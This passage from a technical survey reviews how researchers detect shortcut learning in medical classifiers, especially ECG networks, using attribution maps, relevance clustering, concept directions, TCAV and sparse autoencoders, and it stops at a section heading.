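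Despite the modest ratings, medical professionals surveyed for *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) preferred saliency maps to counterfactual visualisations, which show how an ECG would have to change for the prediction to change. But preference is a poor guide to how faithfully a map reflects the network's computation. In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) had medical experts judge nine methods and also tested the methods by perturbation. The two evaluations disagreed considerably, and the best method depended on which feature of the ECG the network was measuring. The experts could judge only whether a map made sense to them, because they could not see what the network had computed.

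Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) reached the least favourable verdict in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. They trained a network that predicted patients' sex from PTB-XL recordings with 74% accuracy, and used Grad-CAM to explain its predictions. Hicks and colleagues had earlier used the same method on the same task and found that their network concentrated on the downslope of the R wave. In the 2023 study, however, two physicians could not link the highlighted areas to any consistent feature. The maps usually marked different parts of successive QRS complexes or skipped some complexes. Storås and colleagues suggest that median beats might have given clearer maps.

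Among 919 maps of correct predictions, 93.3% of those for women and 60% of those for men were almost entirely dark, meaning low importance. The physicians guessed that the network had learned the characteristics of male ECGs and classified everything else as female. They may be right, but Grad-CAM alone could produce much the same pattern. If the network has a single output that rises for men, evidence that a patient is a woman lowers that output, and Grad-CAM discards negative evidence.

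The physicians trusted the network less after seeing the maps. They suspected that it was reacting to noise, since some of the recordings, made between 1989 and 1996, were of poor quality. Storås and colleagues think the explanation method was more likely to be at fault, because other networks have reached more than 84% accuracy on the same data. This argument is not conclusive, because a network can score well by using noise if the noise differs between men and women. Running the same network on filtered copies of the recordings would have tested the physicians' suspicion directly.

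## Grouping explanations to find unusual ways of reaching a diagnosis

An audit of 10,000 ECGs produces 10,000 attribution maps, too many to read one by one, and averaging them can hide a rare shortcut. Another option is to group the maps by similarity. If a network usually diagnoses a condition from the QRS complex but relies on pacemaker spikes in 50 recordings, the maps of those 50 should resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. An expert then needs to look at only a few examples from each group.

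### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). The auditor picks one class, such as ECGs with left ventricular hypertrophy, and computes an LRP map for each recording in it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, warn against mixing classes, because grouping the maps might then just reproduce the diagnoses.

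After shrinking the maps to a common size, the auditor calculates how similar each pair is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one formula for the similarity of two maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ:

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² ÷ 2σ²).

Here ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖ is the distance between the maps, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. To simplify the result, the auditor can set all similarities to zero except those between each map and its nearest neighbours.

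Spectral clustering looks for groups in the resulting table of similarities, *S*. It calculates the eigenvalues of the matrix

*L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* has the row sums of *S* on its diagonal. If the maps form *g* groups with no similarity between them, exactly *g* eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the auditor looks for a jump in the eigenvalues instead. Take four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. Leaving out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The jump after the second one indicates two groups.

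The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues place each map in a low-dimensional space, where a standard clustering algorithm can group the maps. Researchers often reduce this space to a two-dimensional plot with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar maps close together. An expert then examines recordings from each group to work out what they have in common, paying particular attention to groups far from the rest.

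Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the method on an older kind of image classifier, using photographs of horses. The maps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a line of text that named the picture's source and appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers added this text to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

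SpRAy also revealed that a deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software adds at the edges to make pictures square. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they read maps from all 20 object classes by hand. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing how the software padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output.

If a dataset has many classes, the auditor also has to decide which to examine first. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks classes by how cleanly their groups separate, using Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them. A high score means that the network relies on clearly different features within one class, but it does not show that any of them is a shortcut.

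### From input maps to relevance inside the network

The horse photographs also show a weakness of SpRAy, which treats two input maps as similar only if their high scores are in the same positions. It put upright and wide pictures with the source text into separate groups, probably because the text was in a different place in each. Clustering input maps can therefore find a timestamp that always appears in one corner, but is much less likely to find a ruler, which can lie anywhere in a photograph of a skin lesion and at any angle.

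In ECGs, even the heartbeat causes this problem. Suppose that a network relies on the R peak in two recordings that start at different points in the heartbeat. With four time steps, the maps might be *a* = (0, 1, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 0, 1, 0). Pahde and colleagues measure the difference between maps by cosine distance,

1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 0 for maps with the same pattern and 1 for positive maps that do not overlap. Here it is 1, although the network relied on the same wave both times. Aligning the beats by their R peaks would solve this for the heartbeat, but not for an artefact that is independent of the heartbeat.

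The solution is to group recordings by relevance inside the network. LRP calculates relevance at every layer from the output back to the input, so an auditor can stop at an inner layer and record how much each feature map contributed to the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues took the highest relevance in each feature map, wherever it occurred. In the example, a feature map that responds to R peaks would have a relevance of 1 in both recordings, so the distance between the recordings would be 0.

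The team compared grouping by input maps with grouping by inner relevance on melanoma photographs. Input maps were enough to group images in which a black circle, always in much the same place, surrounds the lesion. Images with rulers formed a group only when the team used inner relevance, and were scattered across the plot of input maps.

Inner relevance could also help with artefacts that overlap the evidence of disease, such as a QRS complex rounded by a filter. Grouping by inner relevance can separate recordings in which the network relies on the rounding from those in which it relies on the heart's signal if different feature maps respond to the two, but probably not if one feature map responds to both.

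The auditor also has to choose a layer. Delzer and Bender separated artificial images by background brightness more clearly with an intermediate layer than with the second-to-last one. For medical images, layers near the end of the network usually gave them the best results. They found suitable layers by trial and error. Maps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily produce clear groups.

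### Prototypes of a diagnosis

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, describe each group statistically instead of only drawing a boundary around it. Their method is called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). Let *ν* be the list of inner relevances for one recording, with one number per feature map. PCX assumes that the lists for a class form several clouds, and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them:

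*p*(*ν*) = Σᵢ λᵢ *N*(*ν*; *μ*ᵢ, **Σ**ᵢ).

Each term is a Gaussian distribution with centre *μ*ᵢ and a spread given by the covariance matrix **Σ**ᵢ. The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and each weight is the share of the class that its Gaussian represents. The centres are the prototypes, which represent typical ways of reaching the diagnosis. Since a centre is only a list of numbers, PCX illustrates it with the nearest training example.

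Suppose an ECG network has three feature maps, which respond to tall R peaks, T waves and a burst of noise. PCX might find one prototype for hypertrophy at (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The second is a shortcut because it relies mostly on noise. A new recording with relevances of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) differs from the first prototype by (−0.3, 0, 0.3), so the network relied less on the R peak and more on the noise than it usually does. If log *p*(*ν*) is very low, the recording resembles none of the prototypes and is worth checking.

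PCX can reveal a shortcut even if the model uses it often, because common ways of reaching a diagnosis get their own prototypes. However, the user must choose the number of clouds, and too few could put a shortcut and a valid strategy in the same cloud. Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on everyday photographs. Some prototypes revealed shortcuts, such as tennis balls in pictures of dogs, and others revealed labelling errors, such as buses in the class "passenger car".

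### Which artefacts the methods found

Pahde and colleagues tested these methods on four medical datasets. They studied artefacts already in the data and added one more to a single class in each dataset.

| Data | Task | Artefacts already present | Planted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,331 skin images | Identify eight types of lesion | Rulers, plasters, skin markings, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
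| 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract | Detect disease | Insertion tubes, mainly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| 28,878 chest X-rays | Detect an enlarged heart | Pacemakers, mainly in patients with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| 21,837 ECGs from PTB-XL | Identify 23 heart conditions | None studied | Static noise in the first second of lead II, in 50% of ECGs with left ventricular hypertrophy |

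The ECG network learned the planted shortcut. Its false-positive rate for hypertrophy was close to zero on clean test recordings, but rose to 43% when the team added the noise to every test recording. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, so a developer checking accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

The next table shows the results for the convolutional networks. For the first two columns of results, the team grouped recordings or images by inner relevance. For the last, they grouped neurons by how similarly the network used them. "Outlying" means the artefact formed a group apart from the rest, and "grouped" means the affected items were close together but did not stand out.

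| Artefact | SpRAy | PCX | Grouping neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise in ECGs (planted) | Grouped | Own prototype | Outlying |
| Timestamp (planted) | Outlying | Own prototype | Grouped |
| Black circle (planted) | Outlying | Own prototype | Outlying |
| Extra brightness (planted) | Outlying | Own prototype | Not found |
| Pacemaker | Outlying | No clear prototype | Outlying |
| Insertion tube | Grouped | Own prototype | Grouped |
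| Ruler | Outlying | Not reported | Outlying |
| Plaster | Outlying | Not reported | Outlying |

No method gave a clear result for every artefact. PCX failed to isolate pacemakers because they appeared in several prototypes, although one neuron that seemed to respond to them was relevant in most of those prototypes. Brightness was hard to find by grouping neurons because the example images for each neuron did not reveal it. In the ECG network, two neurons that responded to the noise stood apart from the others, but the paper's main text lists the noise among the artefacts that may not be clearly detectable as outlying neurons.

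The results also depended on the type of network. In vision transformers, SpRAy and PCX still revealed the extra brightness, but PCX produced no prototype that relied mainly on the timestamp.

These results are encouraging, but they do not establish a detection rate. The researchers judged the plots by eye and already knew which artefacts to look for. They did not report how many harmless groups an auditor would have to examine before reaching a real shortcut. The planted ECG artefact was also easy to find, because the "noise" was a constant high value that always appeared in the same lead and the same second. Mains hum that runs through a whole recording might be harder to find.

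### When most of a class carries the artefact

SpRAy draws attention to outlying groups, which works if shortcuts are rare. In a badly biased dataset, the network may usually reach the diagnosis through the shortcut. Suppose 1,000 ECGs show hypertrophy, and the network relies on an artefact whenever one is present and on the heartbeat otherwise. Let the distance between two recordings be 0.1 if the network relied on the same thing in both, and 0.9 if it did not. The table gives the average distance from one recording to the other 999.

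| Share of the class with the artefact | Recording with artefact | Clean recording |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If 5% of the recordings contain the artefact, they are the outliers, as the auditor hopes, but if 95% contain it, the outliers are the 50 clean recordings. An expert who examined those 50 would find ordinary ECGs in which the network had relied on the heartbeat, and could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. The faulty behaviour occurs in the other 950 recordings, which look normal because they are the majority.

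This probably explains the ECG result of Pahde and colleagues. They added the noise to half of the hypertrophy recordings. SpRAy placed these recordings close together but did not separate them as outliers, while PCX gave the noise its own prototype, which covered 50% of the test data. An auditor should therefore examine the largest groups as well as the unusual ones.

Delzer and Bender tested a more extreme bias with tissue images that differed in colour between two hospitals. In a set of 1,000 images, 98% of those with breast-cancer metastases came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other. A network trained on this set scored 99% on images with the same bias but only 55% on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%.

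Among the cancer images, SpRAy found a small group of 11, eight of which came from the rarer hospital. Among the healthy images, it found no groups that usefully separated the hospitals. The clearest group there consisted of images with a black bar across part of the picture, which distracted from the difference in colour. The hospitals were also hard to separate when neither was rare. In another version of the dataset, where half of the healthy images came from each hospital, only 71% and 65% of the images in the two groups belonged there.

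Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups in these experiments, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the group boundaries on the plots by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the artefact could have reproduced their results. But they were trying to label every image correctly, which is harder than alerting an auditor. A group in which eight of 11 images share an unusual colour might be enough to prompt an investigation, and the black bar was also an artefact worth knowing about.

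If every recording in a class has the artefact, there is no clean group for comparison. In the coronary occlusion study, all the occlusion ECGs came from the theatre. Grouping their maps might have separated patients by the shape of their heartbeats, but it could not have separated theatre recordings from ward recordings. An auditor would have had to recognise the theatre's influence in the relevance patterns of the whole class.

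### Finding several shortcuts at once

Another approach is to compare the network with a less biased one, which can reveal shortcuts even when they are common. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) does this for images with three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second learns the same diagnosis from data roughly balanced for a chosen trait, such as sex. The third learns to predict that trait.

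The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their average attribution, once for each network. It then uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced network's ranking explains from the other two rankings. If the remainders are correlated, the audited network favours the same places as the network that predicts the trait, beyond what the diagnosis seems to require. After standardising the remainders as *z*₁ and *z*₂, the method can break this correlation down by square:

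correlation = [1 ÷ (*R* − 1)] Σᵢ *z*₁ᵢ*z*₂ᵢ,

where *R* is the number of squares. Squares with a positive product form a shortcut map. A second map, made by swapping the roles of the balanced network and the trait network, shows evidence that the audited network shares with the balanced one.

Earlier work by the same group combined all the images into a single map, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some patients. The new method groups the pairs of maps instead. K-means clustering puts each image into one group, while non-negative matrix factorisation describes an image as a mixture of patterns, so one patient's image can show several shortcuts. Achara and colleagues tested five image datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue from several hospitals. They found groups within the same dataset that had different spatial patterns and error rates. Group membership also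 helped them select sets of images containing a large proportion of the network's errors.

The auditor must name the trait in advance and have enough data to balance it, which would have been impossible with the original occlusion and control ECGs. The shortcut maps also need careful reading, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a square can score highly when both networks gave it less weight than expected. The method still depends on position because the grid is fixed. For ECGs, it would need aligned heartbeats and could still miss artefacts that move.

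### Deciding whether an unusual group is a fault

Pahde and colleagues point out that an outlying group may reflect valid medical reasoning that the network rarely needs, rather than a shortcut. For example, an infarction at the back of the heart typically lowers the ST segment in leads V1 to V3 instead of raising it. In a dataset of mostly other infarctions, a network that had learned this correctly would produce a small outlying group. An auditor who treated the group as a fault and removed it would make the network worse for patients with this kind of infarction.

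Some features in the skin images are less obviously artefacts. For melanoma, Pahde and colleagues found outlying neurons that responded to a bluish tint, which they classed as an artefact. But dermatologists recognise a blue-white veil over a lesion as a warning sign of melanoma, so someone has to check whether the colour comes from the camera or the skin. For ordinary moles, PCX produced a prototype based on reddened skin. The redness could come from the patients, the lighting or the lesions.

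Signals are harder to judge because few people can recognise an artefact in them at a glance. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2019) studied 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders and 62 healthy people, who walked barefoot over plates that measured the force under each foot in three directions. The team stretched every step to the same length so that each position in the LRP map always matched the same phase of the step. Pahde and colleagues cite the later journal version as an example of clustering relevance scores into typical and atypical behaviour.

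In the preprint, Slijepcevic and colleagues averaged the LRP scores for each class. They then tested statistically whether the forces differed between classes where the scores were high, and asked a clinical expert to interpret the patterns. Both evaluations broadly supported the explanations. However, the statistical test cannot rule out a shortcut, because an artefact that is more common in one class also creates a real difference between the classes.

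Walking speed shows why the expert's judgement matters. The participants chose their own speed, and speed affects the forces on the plates. If a group of patients stood out because the network relied on signs of slow walking, they might be walking slowly because of a damaged joint, their age or caution in an unfamiliar laboratory. To tell which, an expert would need each patient's speed, age and medical history as well as the maps. The expert should also check how many people the group contains, because the dataset has five recordings per participant and a small group might come entirely from one person.

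## Finding shortcuts in a network's neurons and internal directions

Grouping explanations can show that a network treats certain recordings alike, but an expert still has to work out what they have in common. Auditors can also examine the network's inner layers. If they find a neuron or combination of neurons that responds to static noise, they can check which recordings activate it and test whether the diagnosis depends on it.

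### What a single neuron responds to

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is activation maximisation, which means running many recordings through the network and looking at those that activate the neuron most. Another version adjusts an artificial input until the activation is as high as possible. Neither version shows whether the neuron affects the diagnosis. Relevance maximisation is better suited to an audit because it selects the recordings in which the neuron contributed most to the diagnosis, according to a method such as LRP. Pahde and colleagues used it on the two neurons that had stood apart in their ECG network, and the selected recordings clearly showed the planted noise.

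Many neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so training spreads each feature over a combination of neurons and each neuron helps represent several features. Several neurons can also respond to the same feature.

Suppose neuron A's activation is the height of the R peak plus the noise level, and neuron B's is the height of the R peak alone. The recordings that activate A most will be a mixture of tall R peaks and noisy traces. An auditor who looks at only six of them may see six tall R peaks and conclude that A, like B, has nothing to do with noise.

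### Splitting mixed neurons into separate features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained one on an ECG foundation model, a general-purpose network that developers adapt to many tasks. The foundation model converts every 100 milliseconds of each lead into a list *x* of 768 activations. The autoencoder turns this into a much longer list *z* of 8,192 values, keeps about 128 of them on average, sets the rest to zero, and tries to rebuild the original activations:

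*z* = largest values of *W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*,

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*.

Training mainly minimises the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Because only a few values can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one feature.

Across 16 diagnoses, the best single feature for each had a mean AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the original 768 activations. Some of this improvement may come from having more than ten times as many candidates, since each score is the highest that any candidate reached on the test recordings. One feature was active only at premature beats from the heart's lower chambers, and another on the trembling baseline between QRS complexes in atrial fibrillation.

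Reading thousands of features by hand would take too long, so Duan and colleagues had a language model describe them. They then asked it to predict from each description where the feature would be active in other ECGs. Across 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.65. However, the researchers had first discarded features that were rare, nearly constant or spread over many leads. This filtering makes sense for a catalogue of heart signals but not for an audit, because mains hum in every lead would probably activate such features.

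The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained autoencoders on six ECG foundation models, three times for each setting. On a large set of American hospital ECGs, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means identical. The spaces spanned by the most active features overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. The autoencoders evidently captured much the same information but divided it up differently, so a feature that an auditor labels "noise" in one run may have no close counterpart in another.

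### Turning an artefact into a direction

An autoencoder is useful when nobody knows what to look for, but an auditor who already has examples of an artefact can use a simpler method. Suppose grouping the explanations has turned up 30 recordings with static noise. The auditor runs these and a set of clean recordings through the network and saves the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum separates the two sets. The list of weights, *h*, is the concept direction, also called a concept activation vector (CAV).

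For any other recording *x* with activations *a*(*x*), the bias score is the projection onto this direction:

*s*(*x*) = *h* · *a*(*x*) = Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(*x*).

A recording with a high score probably contains the artefact. Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest value in each feature map, as they did when they grouped recordings.

In the example with neurons A and B, the direction (1, −1) recovers the noise exactly because subtracting B from A removes the height of the R peak.

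| Recording | Neuron A | Neuron B | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall R peak (3), no noise | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Small R peak (1), noise (1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A alone would rank the clean recording above the noisy one.

To improve the direction, the auditor can inspect the highest-scoring recordings among those labelled clean, correct any wrong labels and fit the direction again. The auditor repeats this until the labels stop changing. This way, an expert has to look at only a small part of the dataset.

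### Retrieving and locating the artefact

Pahde and colleagues tested this retrieval on their skin, endoscopy and chest X-ray images. At each layer, they used AUROC and average precision to compare the concept direction with the single neuron that had done best on separate validation images. To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranked list, records the share of images so far that contain the artefact each time another such image appears, and averages these shares. If only the first and fourth images contain the artefact, average precision is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

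The next table gives the results at the tenth convolutional layer of VGG16, one of the networks they tested.

| Artefact | Direction: AUROC | Direction: average precision | Best neuron: AUROC | Best neuron: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Black circle (planted) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Timestamp (planted) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
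| Pacemaker | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Extra brightness (planted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Average precision matters more than AUROC here because most of the artefacts are rare. The best neuron for plasters has an AUROC of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.29, so an annotator working down its ranking of the images would have to look at many without plasters.

Across all the layers and networks tested, the direction had higher average precision than the best single neuron in 50 of 54 comparisons and tied in one. The clearest exceptions were a neuron near the end of ResNet50 that responded to pacemakers (0.95, against 0.77 for the direction) and one in VGG16's last convolutional layer that responded to timestamps (0.83 against 0.43). The linear classifier could have found these neurons, because a single neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0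 for the others. But the classifier had to estimate hundreds of weights from a limited number of examples and probably got some of them wrong, so it makes sense to check the best single neurons as well.

The choice of layer can matter even more. In VGG16, the average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth, perhaps because early layers detect edges and textures rather than whole devices. At the fourth layer, average precision was already 0.97 for extra brightness and 0.85 for timestamps, whose score was highest at that layer and lowest at the last. No single layer suits every artefact, so an auditor has to try several.

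Some of the apparent errors were due to missing labels. Among the highest-scoring images without an artefact label, Pahde and colleagues found a ruler, a pacemaker and a barely visible ink mark. The method is meant to find such cases, and counting them as errors probably made the figures for these artefacts slightly too low.

To locate an artefact within an image, the team explain the bias score instead of the diagnosis. They give each neuron the relevance

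*R*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(*x*),

which is its share of the bias score, and use LRP to pass these shares back to the input. A threshold then turns the resulting map into an outline.

In ResNet50, 74% of the relevance fell on the planted timestamp at the third of the network's four blocks of layers, but only 28% at the first. The best layer for retrieval can be poor for localisation. VGG16's fourth layer was its best for retrieving timestamps, but only 18% of the relevance fell on them there, compared with 53% at the tenth layer.

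The outline of the black circle matched its true area poorly. Their overlap (shared area divided by combined area) never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded mainly to the circle's edge. Such a map may correctly show what the network responds to, but it would mislead anyone who used it to mask the whole artefact.

These tests did not include ECGs. The bias score is likely to be more useful than the map for mains hum, which has no definite position.

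### Testing whether the diagnosis follows the direction

A concept direction can also show whether an artefact affects the diagnosis. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) asks what would happen to the diagnosis score *S* if the layer's activations moved a tiny step along *h*. For one recording, the rate of change is

*d*(*x*) = *h* · ∇*S*(*a*(*x*)),

where ∇*S* is the gradient with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of a class's recordings for which *d*(*x*) is positive. If a step along the noise direction raises the hypertrophy score in 90 of 100 ECGs with hypertrophy, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent influence, and a score near 0 suggests that the concept counts against the diagnosis. Only the sign of each change matters, so 90 tiny increases give the same result as 90 large ones.

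Wagner and colleagues used TCAV to test for properties that their attribution maps could not show, such as the width of the QRS complex. Their concepts were three diagnostic rules, age and sex. For each concept, they trained ten directions on each of ten networks with different starting weights, which gave 100 scores for each layer and diagnosis. They interpreted a result only if the linear classifier was more than 70% accurate, the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25, and that middle half did not include 0.5. They did this for both of their network designs.

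| Concept | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds | For left bundle branch block, against normal | Same |
| R peak in V5 plus S wave in V1 above 3.5 millivolts | For left ventricular hypertrophy | Same |
| Abnormal Q waves | For old infarctions, against normal | Same |
| Age over 75 | For hypertrophy and infarctions, against normal, at one layer | For all four diseases, at two layers |
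| Female sex | For normal and anterior infarction, against inferior infarction and hypertrophy | For normal and left bundle branch block |

The diagnostic rules had the expected effect at almost every layer. The hypertrophy rule did not count consistently against a normal ECG, which is reasonable because many healthy people meet it. The results for sex are the most interesting for an audit. Wagner and colleagues attribute the link between female sex and a normal ECG partly to the different rates of normal ECGs among men and women in PTB-XL. An attribution map could hardly reveal this link, because sex is not located in any particular part of the recording.

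The evidence for the diagnostic rules is weaker than it looks, because the team chose the rule that correlated most strongly with each diagnosis. A direction that separates wide QRS complexes from narrow ones may therefore largely separate patients with left bundle branch block from everyone else. Moving along that direction would then raise the diagnosis score even if the network used a different sign of the disease.

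### Results that change when the network is retrained

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out this problem in a network that detects atrial fibrillation. They cut 84 recordings, each about a day long, into ten-second windows. The network had an AUROC of 0.976 on new patients. The three concepts were irregular spacing of the heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and the distance in time from a change of rhythm.

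At three depths in the network, the team trained 200 directions per concept on random samples of windows and compared their TCAV scores with those of directions trained on random labels. They then repeated the analysis with directions trained only on windows without atrial fibrillation, so that a direction could not simply separate fibrillation from other rhythms. Six of the nine combinations of concept and depth gave the same result. In one of the other three, irregular spacing at the final depth changed from evidence against fibrillation to evidence for it.

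Next, they trained four more copies of the network on the same data with different random seeds, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table shows how many of the five networks had a significant effect for or against fibrillation.

| Concept | Early depth | Middle depth | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular spacing | 5 for | 2 for, 2 against, 1 unclear | 3 for, 2 unclear |
| Abnormal beats | 5 for | 3 for, 2 against | 4 for, 1 unclear |
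| Distance from a rhythm change | 2 for, 3 against | 4 against, 1 unclear | 2 for, 2 against, 1 unclear |

Jennah and colleagues count three of the nine results as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as unstable. In each unstable case, at least two of the new networks had a significant effect in the opposite direction from the original. One of the three replicated results, for distance from a rhythm change at the middle depth, should be inconclusive under the study's own rule because the effect in the original network was not significant.

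The study shows that the direction of an effect can depend on the random seed, but it tested only five copies of one network design, too few to show how often this happens. The directions may also reflect differences between patients, because the control removed only the fibrillation label and all the windows came from 84 recordings. The study does not contradict Wagner and colleagues, whose concepts were more closely tied to the diagnoses. Their conditions also allowed some disagreement, since two of the ten networks could have shown the opposite effect with 0.5 still outside the middle half of the scores.

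As with attribution maps, a reversal may reflect real differences between the networks, so a developer who retrains a network has to repeat the TCAV audit. Training more directions on the original network can't replace a new audit, because all 200 directions behind each result came from a single network. They could give consistent results even if a retrained copy would behave differently.

### When a feature is readable but not used

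A bias score shows that a layer contains information about an artefact, but later layers may not use that information. Suppose the diagnosis score in the earlier example equals the activation of neuron B. A minus B still gives the noise exactly, but adding noise to a recording changes only A, so the diagnosis stays the same.

TCAV fails to reveal this. The gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with the direction (1, −1) is −1 for every recording. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly implies that noise counts strongly against the diagnosis. The mistake comes from the negative weight on B, which the classifier needed only to cancel a distractor, the height of the R peak. Pahde and colleagues therefore prefer classifier weights for retrieving artefacts, but to model how an artefact changes the activations, they prefer a direction based on the covariance between the activations and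 the artefact label.

TCAV can also miss a shortcut that a network uses. The ECG network of Pahde and colleagues clearly relied on the planted noise, yet its TCAV score differed from 0.5 by only 0.06. After the team corrected the network by removing the noise direction from its activations, the false-positive rate for hypertrophy on noisy ECGs fell from 43% to 2%, but the TCAV score's difference from 0.5 grew to 0.10. Judged by TCAV alone, the corrected network would seem slightly more biased than the original.

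The measure worked better in the convolutional image networks with planted shortcuts, where the difference before correction was between 0.17 and 0.34. It may have failed on ECGs because the team calculated the score from recordings that already contained the noise. If the network's response had levelled off, a little more noise would have made almost no difference, just as a saliency map can be blank at a very high ST segment.

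Removing a feature is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. Duan and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the foundation model's activations, identified the autoencoder feature that contributed most to each prediction, and set it to zero. The log-odds score for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62 on average, while removing a random feature of similar strength had no effect. Because the predictor and the step from features back to activations are both linear, the score had to fall by the contribution that the team had already measured. The test shows that one feature can account for a substantial part of a prediction, but not how a diagnostic network with further nonlinear layers would react.

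### Attention heads that respond to text on X-rays

Auditors can also examine the attention heads in a vision transformer. Each layer has several heads, which determine how much information to take from each patch of the image. A head's weights add up to 1 and are easy to display as a map.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) compared all 144 attention heads of one transformer on chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head in the eighth layer gave 34.6% of its attention to the patch with the text. An even spread across the 196 patches would give each 0.5%, and no other head gave any patch more than 12.4%. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the eighth-layer head's average attention to the corner was more than twice that to the centre.

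To test whether the text was responsible, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a uniform grey patch, but the patch itself attracted the head's attention. They then filled the corner with a realistic continuation of the surrounding tissue. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 affected X-rays and barely changed in the other 77. This is good evidence that the head responds to the contents of the corner. However, the affected corners had higher contrast than the others, so the head may respond to any strong local contrast and not to text in particular.

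The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from another dataset. Two other transformers had heads that favoured it in 80% and 88% of the original X-rays. Training all the layers on a small set of X-rays left 121 of the 123 cases unchanged.

However, the researchers found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, not for diagnosis. A preference for high-contrast corners becomes a shortcut only if a diagnosis depends on it, and evidence for this is missing. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a transformer that other developers had trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more suspicious heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. The difference between the groups was not significant in either case.

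Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other heads carry the same information, so removing three makes no specific difference. They warn that tests of a network's output cannot detect such a shortcut. But the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the text has no influence on the diagnosis. Filling in the corner does not distinguish between these explanations either, because that experiment measured attention, not the diagnosis. A better test would erase the text and compare the classifier's diagnoses before and after. If the classifier relied on the text through any combination of heads, the diagnoses should change more often in the X-rays with text than in the others.

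## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the recording or the network

Attribution maps, groups of explanations and concept directions can all suggest that a network relies on mains hum, but none shows what the network would do without it. To find out, an auditor has to intervene, which means changing the suspected cause, holding everything else fixed and measuring the effect on the diagnosis. The auditor can change either the recording or the network.

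### Adding and removing the artefact

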